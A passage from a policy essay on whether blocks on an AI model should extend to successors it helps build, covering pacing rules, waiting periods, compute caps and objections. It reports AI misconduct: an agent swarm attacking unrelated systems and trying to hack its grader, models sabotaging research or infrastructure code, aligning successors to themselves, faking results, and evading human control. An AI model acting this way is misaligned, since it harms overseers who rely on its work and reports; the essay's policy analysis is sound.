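The copies rule is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows which weights it started from and usually knows which model it used as a teacher. It suits a block on a specific skill such as cyberattack, since copying A's weights or training on its answers is the most direct way to reproduce the skill. It is much less useful for a block on AI research, where the worry is that A will design or build something better than itself, which it can do without passing on any weights. Developers could also argue about mixed cases like the larger K2 models, which had new weights but were trained heavily on other models' text.

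The contribution rule comes closest to what supporters of the second view want, because it covers B. But it requires far more information, since a regulator would have to know what A wrote, which of that work the developer kept and how much it mattered. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) examined how people trace the ancestry of models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found scattered registries and undocumented base models. A large developer should find it easier to trace its own work, since A runs on its servers and leaves logs. But at a company where A writes most of the code, the logs would show that A had worked on nearly everything, and the regulator would still have to decide which of that work was material.

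The developer bar avoids that problem because nobody has to trace which models A helped build. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends selecting developers for review instead of individual models, because a system's abilities come from a combination of the base model, the software around it and the computing power it runs on. Such a rule would still cover a renamed copy or a model built with A's unrecorded help.

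Anthropic's bar on "further covered models" is close to this version, though it would apply only to deployment. A bar of this kind also ends at the wrong time. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale by adding a classifier, without changing the model. If a similar fix to A ended the bar, the developer could immediately release B with any faulty code or data it got from A. But if A proved hard to repair, the bar would hold back a later model even if nothing was wrong with it.

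A research ban acts earlier than the other three. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a general version, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. The group proposes this mainly to delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. Auditors would judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if companies exploited them.

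Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research. A ban on releasing A would then automatically bar the company's researchers from using it. Of all these proposals, this one most directly links a block on a model to its use in building later ones. Under the nine-month rule, a block would not affect internal use, so if the government blocked A ten months after its training ended, the developer could still use it to build B.

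The research ban doesn't cover work A has already done. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate training data early and save it for later, and a company that expected a block on A could do the same. A regulator could therefore combine the ban with the contribution rule, so that the ban stops new help from the day of the block and the review covers the help A gave before then. Using both seems better than using either alone, at least where officials blocked A for its research skill or because they suspected it of sabotage. For a block on cyberattack alone, the copies rule and a good test of B's hacking skill might be enough.

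### Whether coverage would ever end

The most serious objection to the contribution rule is that it has no stopping point. Supporters of the first view point out that A's influence would pass through B to a third model, C, and eventually to everything the company makes. A block imposed in 2026 could still be delaying models in 2030 whose developers had never used A. The rule would then no longer separate suspect models from others, and reviewers would spend most of their time on models with no particular reason for concern.

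One reply is to set a threshold and ignore contributions below it. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and any regulator would need to answer a similar question. A threshold would exclude trivial cases, such as a model for which A fixed a few typos. It would not end the chain by itself, because A might contribute a great deal to B, and B as much to C.

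The regulator could end the chain of reviews by limiting how many generations need review, for example by reviewing B but not C. But a developer could then train a cheap B it never meant to release, use it to build C and claim that C needed no review. The regulator could prevent this by counting only generations that had passed review toward the limit. Once B passed, models built with its help would need no further review because of the block on A, unless they also used A's work directly. If B failed or skipped its review, C would need review. This seems the most promising reply, since the chain would end only after someone had checked a model in it. But it relies heavily on B's review, because a fault missed there would pass into every later model, and B's record would show no problem.

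Lawmakers could also set an expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them, and that the whole scheme end after nine years unless Congress renews it. Seventy-two hours would be far too short to examine what A had done over months of work on B. annawang expects even the basic testing period to get longer, because more capable models have problems that take longer to appear, for example in long tasks or when many copies work together. An expiry date protects developers from a regulator who never reaches a decision, but any fault in B's weights would remain after that date.

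The last reply is to release B as soon as the evidence shows that it is safe. This is fair in principle but hard in practice. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether stronger AI systems might try to escape or weaken human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. A developer required to prove that B had no hidden fault might never succeed, but if the regulator had to prove that there was one, the second view would give much the same results as the first.

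The burden of proof could shift from the developer to the regulator after a fixed period. Until then, the developer would have to show what A contributed and let reviewers test B with tools that A had no part in making. Afterward, the regulator would need positive evidence of danger to keep B off the market. The emergency power in the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint places the burden on the government from the start, and a court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

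### Harmless help and missing records

Critics can also object that extended review punishes harmless help. A may only have tidied B's documentation or sped up a program that moves files. A regulator could answer by matching the review to the reason for the block. If officials blocked A for its hacking skill, reviewers could examine the training data and grades A supplied and ignore the file-moving program.

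This works less well if officials blocked A because they suspected it of working against its developer. In the hypothetical case at Google DeepMind, the misaligned model does its damage through routine infrastructure code that nobody thinks to check, so a review after such a block would have to cover routine work too. How much work extended review takes therefore depends heavily on why officials blocked the model, and a law that set a single scope for every case would be too broad for some and too narrow for others.

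A related objection is that if records of A's help lead to delays, developers have a reason to keep fewer of them. For a similar reason, annawang rejects a delay that would apply to training the next version of a model as well as to using the current one, and expects that developers would respond to it by submitting fewer versions for testing.

Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring the same records from every large developer, whether or not any of its models was under a block. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* recommends writing the record as each step runs and keeping it separate from the resulting model, which would make it harder to construct a convenient history later. The regulator could also presume that A had made a material contribution wherever records were missing. That would be reasonable for a company that ran A on its own servers, but harsh on a small firm that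 had built on a downloaded model with undocumented ancestors. The presumption should therefore probably apply only to developers above a size threshold.

Even with good records, a developer could replace A with an equally capable model that no government had restricted. B might then be ready just as soon and be just as dangerous, but it would not prompt a review because no restricted model had helped build it.

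## Third view: limit the pace of AI-driven development, not particular models

A regulator who takes the third view is concerned with how fast AI systems are improving their successors, and so thinks the rules should limit a developer's research as a whole. A block on Model A would not lead to a review of Model B, because this regulator doesn't mind whether a restricted model helped build B. B's developer would still face the same limits on the pace of its research as every other large developer, even if no government had ever restricted one of its models.

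Most of the public case for this view dates from the second half of 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow development. Amodei published two essays on the subject, in September and November.

### Why speed might be the danger

People need time to study a new model, find its faults and build defences against its misuse. If each model helps build the next one sooner, that time shrinks. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement, warned that AI abilities might grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control the results. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

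Keeping people in charge of each step may not help if the steps come too quickly. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines a process in which AI does all the work and humans only approve it. At some point they may no longer understand the process, but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program, few people will overrule a superhuman AI about an even more capable one.

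Blocking a single model does little to help reviewers keep up, because every model in the chain might pass its own tests while reviewers fall further behind. A limit on pace is also easier to administer than extended review in one respect, because nobody has to work out which model wrote what or how many generations a review should cover.

However, a slower process can still produce a dangerous model. If A has put a fault into B's training code, a two-month delay only postpones the problem unless someone uses the time to look for the fault.

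### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for a change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation.

The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

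The two reasons depend on each other. Faster progress would be less alarming if models became better behaved at the same rate, but Amodei fears they won't.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn from. Studying them to solve today's problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these faults. Amodei argues that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities.

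The September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government help because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Amodei also stresses that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, not halting training. Outsiders would confirm that the company has taken enough time.

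Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with Amodei within hours, as did Elon Musk. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Others wanted to go further than Amodei, including the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which reached Congress the same month.

### What the law would require

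The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30. It outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The first two parts belong to the first view, since they judge one model at a time, but they cover activity inside the company that Anthropic's June framework did not clearly cover. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) quotes passages that would let the government block internal training and internal use as well as release. That removes most of the doubt about what "deployment" covers.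 If A were dangerous, an agency could stop the developer from using it to build B.

Embedded evaluators would watch the process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes". An evaluator with that access could see that A had graded B's training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has already brought in the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on these terms.

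No limit on the pace of development could work without this, though none of it would set a limit by itself. A company does its research on its own servers, so outsiders would otherwise have to take its word that it was waiting.

### How a waiting period works

The fourth part of Amodei's outline bears most directly on successor models. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a broad range of activities, from having AI write code for filtering data to having future models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and proposes a waiting period as a way to set a limit.

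Under this view, after a developer finished a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", nobody would be allowed to use it to improve the abilities of future frontier models for a set time. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security staff may still use the model during that time. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may extend it.

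Suppose A finishes training on March 1. For the next two weeks, Anthropic's safety researchers can test A, and security staff can have it search the company's systems for vulnerabilities. The researchers working on B have to use an older model until March 15, when they can start using A. If B also advances the frontier, it has its own wait when it is finished.

The wait is therefore a temporary block on one use of a model. It applies to every model that is a large enough step forward, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous, and it ends automatically. It leaves A available for other work, and nobody has to review B because of A's help. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule works the same way but with a much longer wait, while annawang's proposal would allow only safety testing during the wait.

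A fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. If a company takes six months to build a successor, 14 days adds at most about 8%. If AI cuts the work to four weeks, the same wait can add 50%. The wait also limits the number of generations, so "speed limit" is a fair name for it. Even if every other step took no time, a company that needed each new model's help to build the next could produce no more than 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The rule slows development only slightly today, when the loop is fairly slow, and would matter most in the runaway case that Amodei fears.

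The rule has some gaps. A company might reach a large improvement through a series of small ones, none big enough to trigger the wait. It might also use a half-trained model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, and a wait that starts when training ends would not prevent that.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. For example, a practice environment that teaches a model to write secure code also improves its coding in general. Without the exemption, though, the rule would slow the safety research that the delay is meant to allow time for. Embedded evaluators could check how staff used the model, but they would have to make many close judgments about whether the work was for safety.

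### Anthropic's other delays

Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if progress is too slow. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, and delayed the full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. These last two steps fit the first view, because they are ordinary restrictions on models that the company thinks are not yet safe enough.

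Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following. This may slow the development loop more than the delay to one training run, since it takes some people away from capabilities research altogether.

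Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the training delay slowed Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would now use its computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader answered that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could also settle the question, if their terms allow them to publish what they see.

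The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes this to pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Amodei wants a law because a company that waits alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting.

### How much time the measures would buy

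The AI Futures Project tried to estimate the effect of these measures with its model of AI progress. Lifland, writing for the group, used two milestones. The first is an AI as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate that work. The second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
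|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

In both cases, the first milestone slips by roughly the length of a single wait and the second by about twice that. The delays don't pile up over many generations, probably because researchers keep working during each wait, using a model that is only slightly out of date.

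The six-week training delay does even less. The group's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher. Lifland considers it worse than the 14-day wait because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Staff can keep looking for better training methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

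Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right about the launch date of Anthropic's next model, which matters to customers and investors. But we can learn less from that date about when AI will become dangerous, which is the date pacing is supposed to move.

These figures all come from a forecasting model of something that has never happened, so the exact number of days deserves little weight. The ranking is more believable, because a rule that limits which AI models researchers may use affects all their work, while a delay to one training run leaves most of it unaffected.

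### Thresholds or limits on computing power

The fifth part of Amodei's outline describes two ways to slow the whole frontier. The government could cap the computing power companies use for AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about the second, because a company can earn permission to continue by making its models safer.

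Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI took a similar position in a post a few hours later. They wrote that progress past each threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). OpenAI has also delayed the pre-training of its next flagship model.

Thresholds make the third view similar to the first, because both depend on testing each model. A cap on computing power does not require such tests, and it would slow the work on B whether A, an older model or a human was doing it.

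This is why Lifland prefers caps for now. Given the state of the science, regulators deciding case by case would constantly make disputable judgments. But a cap treats careful and careless developers alike, and regulators would have to distinguish computing for research from computing for customers. A cap also wouldn't stop researchers from finding ways to get more out of the same chips, which is one of the things AI may be best at.

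Even people who support thresholds may not agree on where to put them. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. One person withdrew because no reasonable list seemed possible. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

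Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they had different outcomes in mind. Some people imagine a stronger version of today's AI, which mostly stays in the digital world. Others imagine AI that runs factories and acts in the physical world by itself, or AI whose reasoning humans cannot follow at all. Better computer security might be enough for the first outcome but would hardly matter for the last. Legislators writing a law based on thresholds would have to choose which of these outcomes to prepare for.

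In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes a related complaint about the whole debate, that pacing is popular partly because nobody has said exactly what it involves. It is much easier to favour slowing down than to defend any particular mechanism, and if nobody works out the details now, politicians may rush to adopt a bad version.

### Measuring the pace first

The employees who signed the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, so that the option would exist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that the companies should start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

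Two members of Congress, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, wrote the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the bill's three main provisions. CAISI, the federal centre that already tests frontier models, would track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators could request a company's internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Federal tests before deployment would have to cover a model's ability to do AI research.

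The figures on unreviewed work would also help a regulator who took the second view, since only the developer knows how much of A's work on B people have read.

The bill would not limit anything, though. Its sponsors describe the request power as an addition to testing agreements between government and industry, and Whitesides refers to labs that "partner with federal evaluators". A developer without such an agreement might have little to disclose. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint also relies on measurement, and its evaluator would have no power to block.

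There is a good case for starting with monitoring, because limiting the pace of development requires measuring it, and outsiders rarely get the access to do so. METR had such access when it recently found that AI help had nearly doubled the rate of improvement of Anthropic's models. But measurement only helps if somebody can act on the result soon enough. If the time between model generations shortened from months to weeks, Congress could not pass a law before developers had built several more. A bill that combined monitoring with a waiting period, triggered when the measured pace passed a set level, would deal with this better than monitoring alone.

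### Rivals who do not slow down

All these measures put the developers who adopt them at a greater disadvantage if other developers ignore them. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's second essay came out, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the July signatories, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

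People often describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. At the FAR.AI event, some applied it to recursive self-improvement. They argued that everyone would be better off if nobody started it, but each company or country would gain by starting it. Others there thought the comparison was wrong, and Conitzer examines whether it fits and what that depends on.

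One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a developer that sees about an 80% chance of things going well if it moves quickly itself, but only 60% if someone else does. On these estimates, stopping alone looks like a mistake if a rival is going to race anyway.

If the rival is willing to hold back, the developer's choice depends on how much it values winning. Suppose the outcome in which both hold back is worth 100 and a disaster is worth 0. With an 80% chance of success, racing ahead alone is worth more than 100 only if the developer values winning at more than 125. A developer who values winning that highly will be tempted to cheat on any agreement, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer who values it at 110 would rather hold back as long as the rival does too.

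If each developer would wait provided the other did, embedded evaluators might be enough, because they could assure each that the other was really waiting. If a developer would still be tempted to race ahead, the law would need penalties large enough to outweigh the gain. The more dangerous a developer believes the race to be, the less it expects to gain from cheating, so an honest account of the risks would help an agreement last.

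Within the United States, a law could bind all the large companies. China is the harder problem, and Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about it. Amodei believes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. The plan is to slow down at home, seek agreement with China where possible, and keep export controls on chips.

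Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. In his September essay, Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but in his November essay he says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A domestic slowdown that used up the whole lead would therefore still fall short of two years. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, but that takes time as well.

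The AI Futures Project therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group develops this proposal in a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

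A deal on that scale may be out of reach. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay from March 2026, is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about restraint between countries. It does identify one source of leverage, since frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Governments can count chips and monitor data centres far more easily than they can trace what a model contributed to its successor, so an international agreement would probably have to limit computing power, whatever rule a country used at home.

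If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while looking for ways to slow China down.

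## Fourth view: leave the use of AI in research unrestricted

A regulator who takes the fourth view leaves developers free to use any model in their own research. If the government has barred Model A from public release, A's developer can still use it to build Model B, and B doesn't need a review just because A helped build it.

Few people defend this position as a whole. Most of the arguments for it come from writers who want AI regulated in some other way. Some of these arguments are against any limit on AI research, and others only against extended review.

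### Whether blocking one model achieves much

After the US government blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that the danger came from a general rise in AI abilities, not from any one model. Much of a model's power depends on its harness, the ordinary software that connects it to users and to tools such as web search. According to Schneier, a company in Prague had matched Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results with a much smaller model and a better harness. He expected other leading models to catch up within a few months, and open-source ones within a year, so a ban could only briefly delay the problem.

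Extended review looks even weaker on this view. By the time a reviewer had traced what A contributed to B, many other models might have A's hacking skill. A could also make an older, unrestricted model more dangerous by writing a better harness for it, which would produce no successor to review.

But a short delay can be worthwhile. Organisations with early access to Mythos used it to find and patch many flaws in their own software, and a few more months would let them patch more. Schneier agrees that a delay might help if people used it to decide what to do, though he doubts they would.

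If A helps its developer finish B sooner, A is also part of the reason abilities are rising. So Schneier's argument works well against blocking one model for a skill that others will soon have, and against extending that block to its successors. It does not work against limits on every developer, which Schneier complains nobody can impose. He wants public money for open-source models whose origins and biases anyone can examine, which would also make a model's ancestry easier to trace.

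WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes a more general test from Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, who asks whether a particular restriction reduces the risk or mainly slows down people trying to make systems safer.

### What the "self" in self-improvement is

Many people want to restrict AI research because they fear that self-improvement will run out of control. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A model needs a signal of what counts as better, and it can improve only as well as that signal allows. In maths and coding, a program can check answers automatically, and developers have used such checks to train much stronger models. Salvaggio argues that this doesn't show models are getting better at the other things they would need to do to improve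 themselves. Agents working together are usually copies with the same training, and Salvaggio expects their work to degrade into noise without fresh input, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on research that can't be graded automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

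The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the team repeated one of the two tests.

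Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and both companies have since released stronger models. The team also accepts that the weakness might not last. Its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that AI progress could speed up dramatically if such bottlenecks turn out to be easy to remove. If they are hard to remove, Amdahl's law applies, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by:

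1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole goes only about twice as fast. If AI can do 90% of the work at that speed, the whole goes about nine times as fast, and at 99% about fifty times. The work AI can't speed up therefore limits progress strongly now, but that limit could weaken quickly as AI takes over the last few tasks.

Salvaggio's argument counts mainly against rules meant to prevent a runaway loop. It is no reason to ignore a fault that A has passed to B, because A could pass on a fault even in a loop that humans run slowly and carefully. It even supports extended review in one respect. If each improvement depends on a signal that replaces human judgment, and A supplied that signal by grading B's answers, then a reviewer should check A's grades first.

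### Whether capable AI would hold back

The law professor Peter Salib has a different reason to doubt that AI will improve itself without limit. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to do so would choose not to. The paper makes three claims:

1. An AI system has reason to fear a more capable one, even an improved version of itself.
2. AI systems able to improve themselves will probably recognise this danger, and so will avoid doing it until they can make it safe.
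3. These systems could cooperate to prevent self-improvement, even if each was tempted to go ahead.

The first claim is that an AI has the same reason to worry about its successor as humans have to worry about AI. Suppose a company trains an AI to make paper clips. The AI earns its rewards by bending metal and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a better AI with the same rewards, but this one finds that casting clips in a mould is more efficient and comes to value casting. To the first AI, the second is a dangerous failure. The first AI can't simply copy its goals into the second, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

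Something similar has happened on a small scale. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

The second claim depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Improving AI is harder, and making an improved AI share its builder's goals is harder still, because nobody has managed it. If an AI gains the abilities in that order, it would see the danger before it could build a successor, and would wait until it could make the successor share its goals. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the AI systems had any influence over it.

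For the third claim, Salib notes that AI systems might be able to show one another their code, or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. They would also be very few at first, which makes cooperation easier.

The main claim, that capable systems would hold back, does not look strong on the evidence so far. Salib found that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, yet much more capable models now help with AI development whenever staff ask. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic video in which the company says its Mythos model got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days, with almost no human help. Such work had once taken dozens of engineers months.

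This is not a decisive test, because Salib is writing about systems that pursue their own goals and can build a successor by themselves. But a company only needs an AI that does the work it is given, even if that AI has no wish to improve itself. Salib makes much the same point in a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), where he says that the leading companies are deliberately building systems to improve AI, so AI self-improvement may well happen anyway.

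An AI might also fail to notice the danger if its goals changed gradually. One reader of Salib's shorter forum version pointed out that a successor whose values had drifted would want to keep its new values.

If Salib is right, the case for extended review gets stronger. He suggests that AI systems trying to stop progress could corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code or produce false results. A model that feared its successor would have a motive to do this to B, and a regulator would have good reason to check its work. Salib says his arguments "do not counsel against careful regulation", though he warns that rules aimed at unlikely dangers could hold back work that makes AI safer. He also wants close scrutiny of human attempts to improve AI with narrow AI tools.

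### How fast the rest of society changes

Even if AI research speeds up, its effects elsewhere may come slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. In medicine, for instance, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. The three researchers would ask how to make trials faster without defeating their purpose.

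They criticise some of the AI industry's opponents for relying mainly on slower AI progress to keep society safe. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they would put more effort into reforming institutions and strengthening society's ability to withstand harm. They would treat making models behave as intended as only one defence among many.

Some harms don't depend on slow organisations, which weakens this argument. A hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, but an attacker can use a new model against the hospital the day the model comes out. AI companies also adopt their own products unusually quickly. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from around $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to a new model. The slow pace of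 change in hospitals and courts is therefore weak evidence of how soon B will be ready.

Kapoor and colleagues do not argue against all restrictions. They write that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and they take the prospect of recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. But their argument does suggest that extended review should not be the first priority. If many capable models will circulate anyway, a government with limited staff might protect more people by helping hospitals and utilities fix their software than by working out which model wrote B's training code.

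### Safety research that needs the best models

Safety researchers use the strongest models too, so restricting A could slow the work meant to make B safe. In the Anthropic trial on supervising stronger models, Claude agents made far more progress than two human researchers. If A is the best available model and its developer can't use it, safety researchers there would have to rely on weaker models. Security staff would also lose A's help in finding weaknesses in the company's systems.

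A regulator could reply by exempting safety research, as Anthropic does during its 14-day wait, though such an exemption is hard to enforce. It also makes less sense if officials blocked A because they suspected it of working against its developer, since A's safety research would then be among the least trustworthy work it could do.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study presented weak negative results as real findings, which is another reason for caution. This wastes time in most research, but in safety research a poorly designed test that finds no deception could lead a company to release a deceptive model. So for now, the loss from restricting AI may be smaller for open-ended safety questions than for those with a clear score.

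This objection is strongest against a ban on all internal use, and it also applies to a research ban without exemptions. It is much weaker against extended review, because staff can keep using A while someone reviews B. The harm would come if the review also kept B from safety researchers, and a regulator could avoid that by letting them study B during the review.

### Competition with China

Salib writes that American AI companies often justify their work by saying that if they stop, competitors in China will carry on. He thinks they have a point, because no international body could enforce a promise by either country to stop. Extended review would add to the problem, because it could hold back an American company's model B but not a Chinese model distilled from A.

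How much this matters depends on how long the review takes. If the United States leads by six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a two-month review would use up at most a third of the lead, and probably less, since research would continue during the review. A review with no deadline could use up the whole lead. The argument from China counts against any restriction that only one country adopts, but it is a better reason to limit how long extended review takes than to reject it.

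Being first is also less of an advantage if the model has a hidden fault, because the country that deploys it first will be the first to suffer from the fault. Schneier rejects the idea of a race with China altogether and calls AI a problem for the whole species.

### Who may use the strongest model

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, gives the most direct defence of unrestricted research. In June 2026, Anthropic announced hidden limits on how much Fable 5 would help outsiders build frontier language models, a policy it withdrew after researchers protested. In posts that Willison quotes in full, Howard objected that Anthropic was limiting everyone else while still using its best model for its own research, which would let the leading company move further ahead and gain more power over the others.

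Howard said that a company that really wanted to slow self-improvement should stop using the top-ranked model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

That doesn't quite follow. If a rival used the leader's model to build a better one, the frontier would advance, and the rival would become the leader and have to stop in turn. The companies would keep overtaking one another. Howard's rule would not stop progress, though it would still narrow the gap between the companies and might slow the leader.

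Howard offered the rule only as a test of other people's sincerity. He does not want to slow self-improvement at all, and would "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". This is an argument against every restriction in this debate, including extended review. The main difficulty is that open access also helps careless developers and attackers, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

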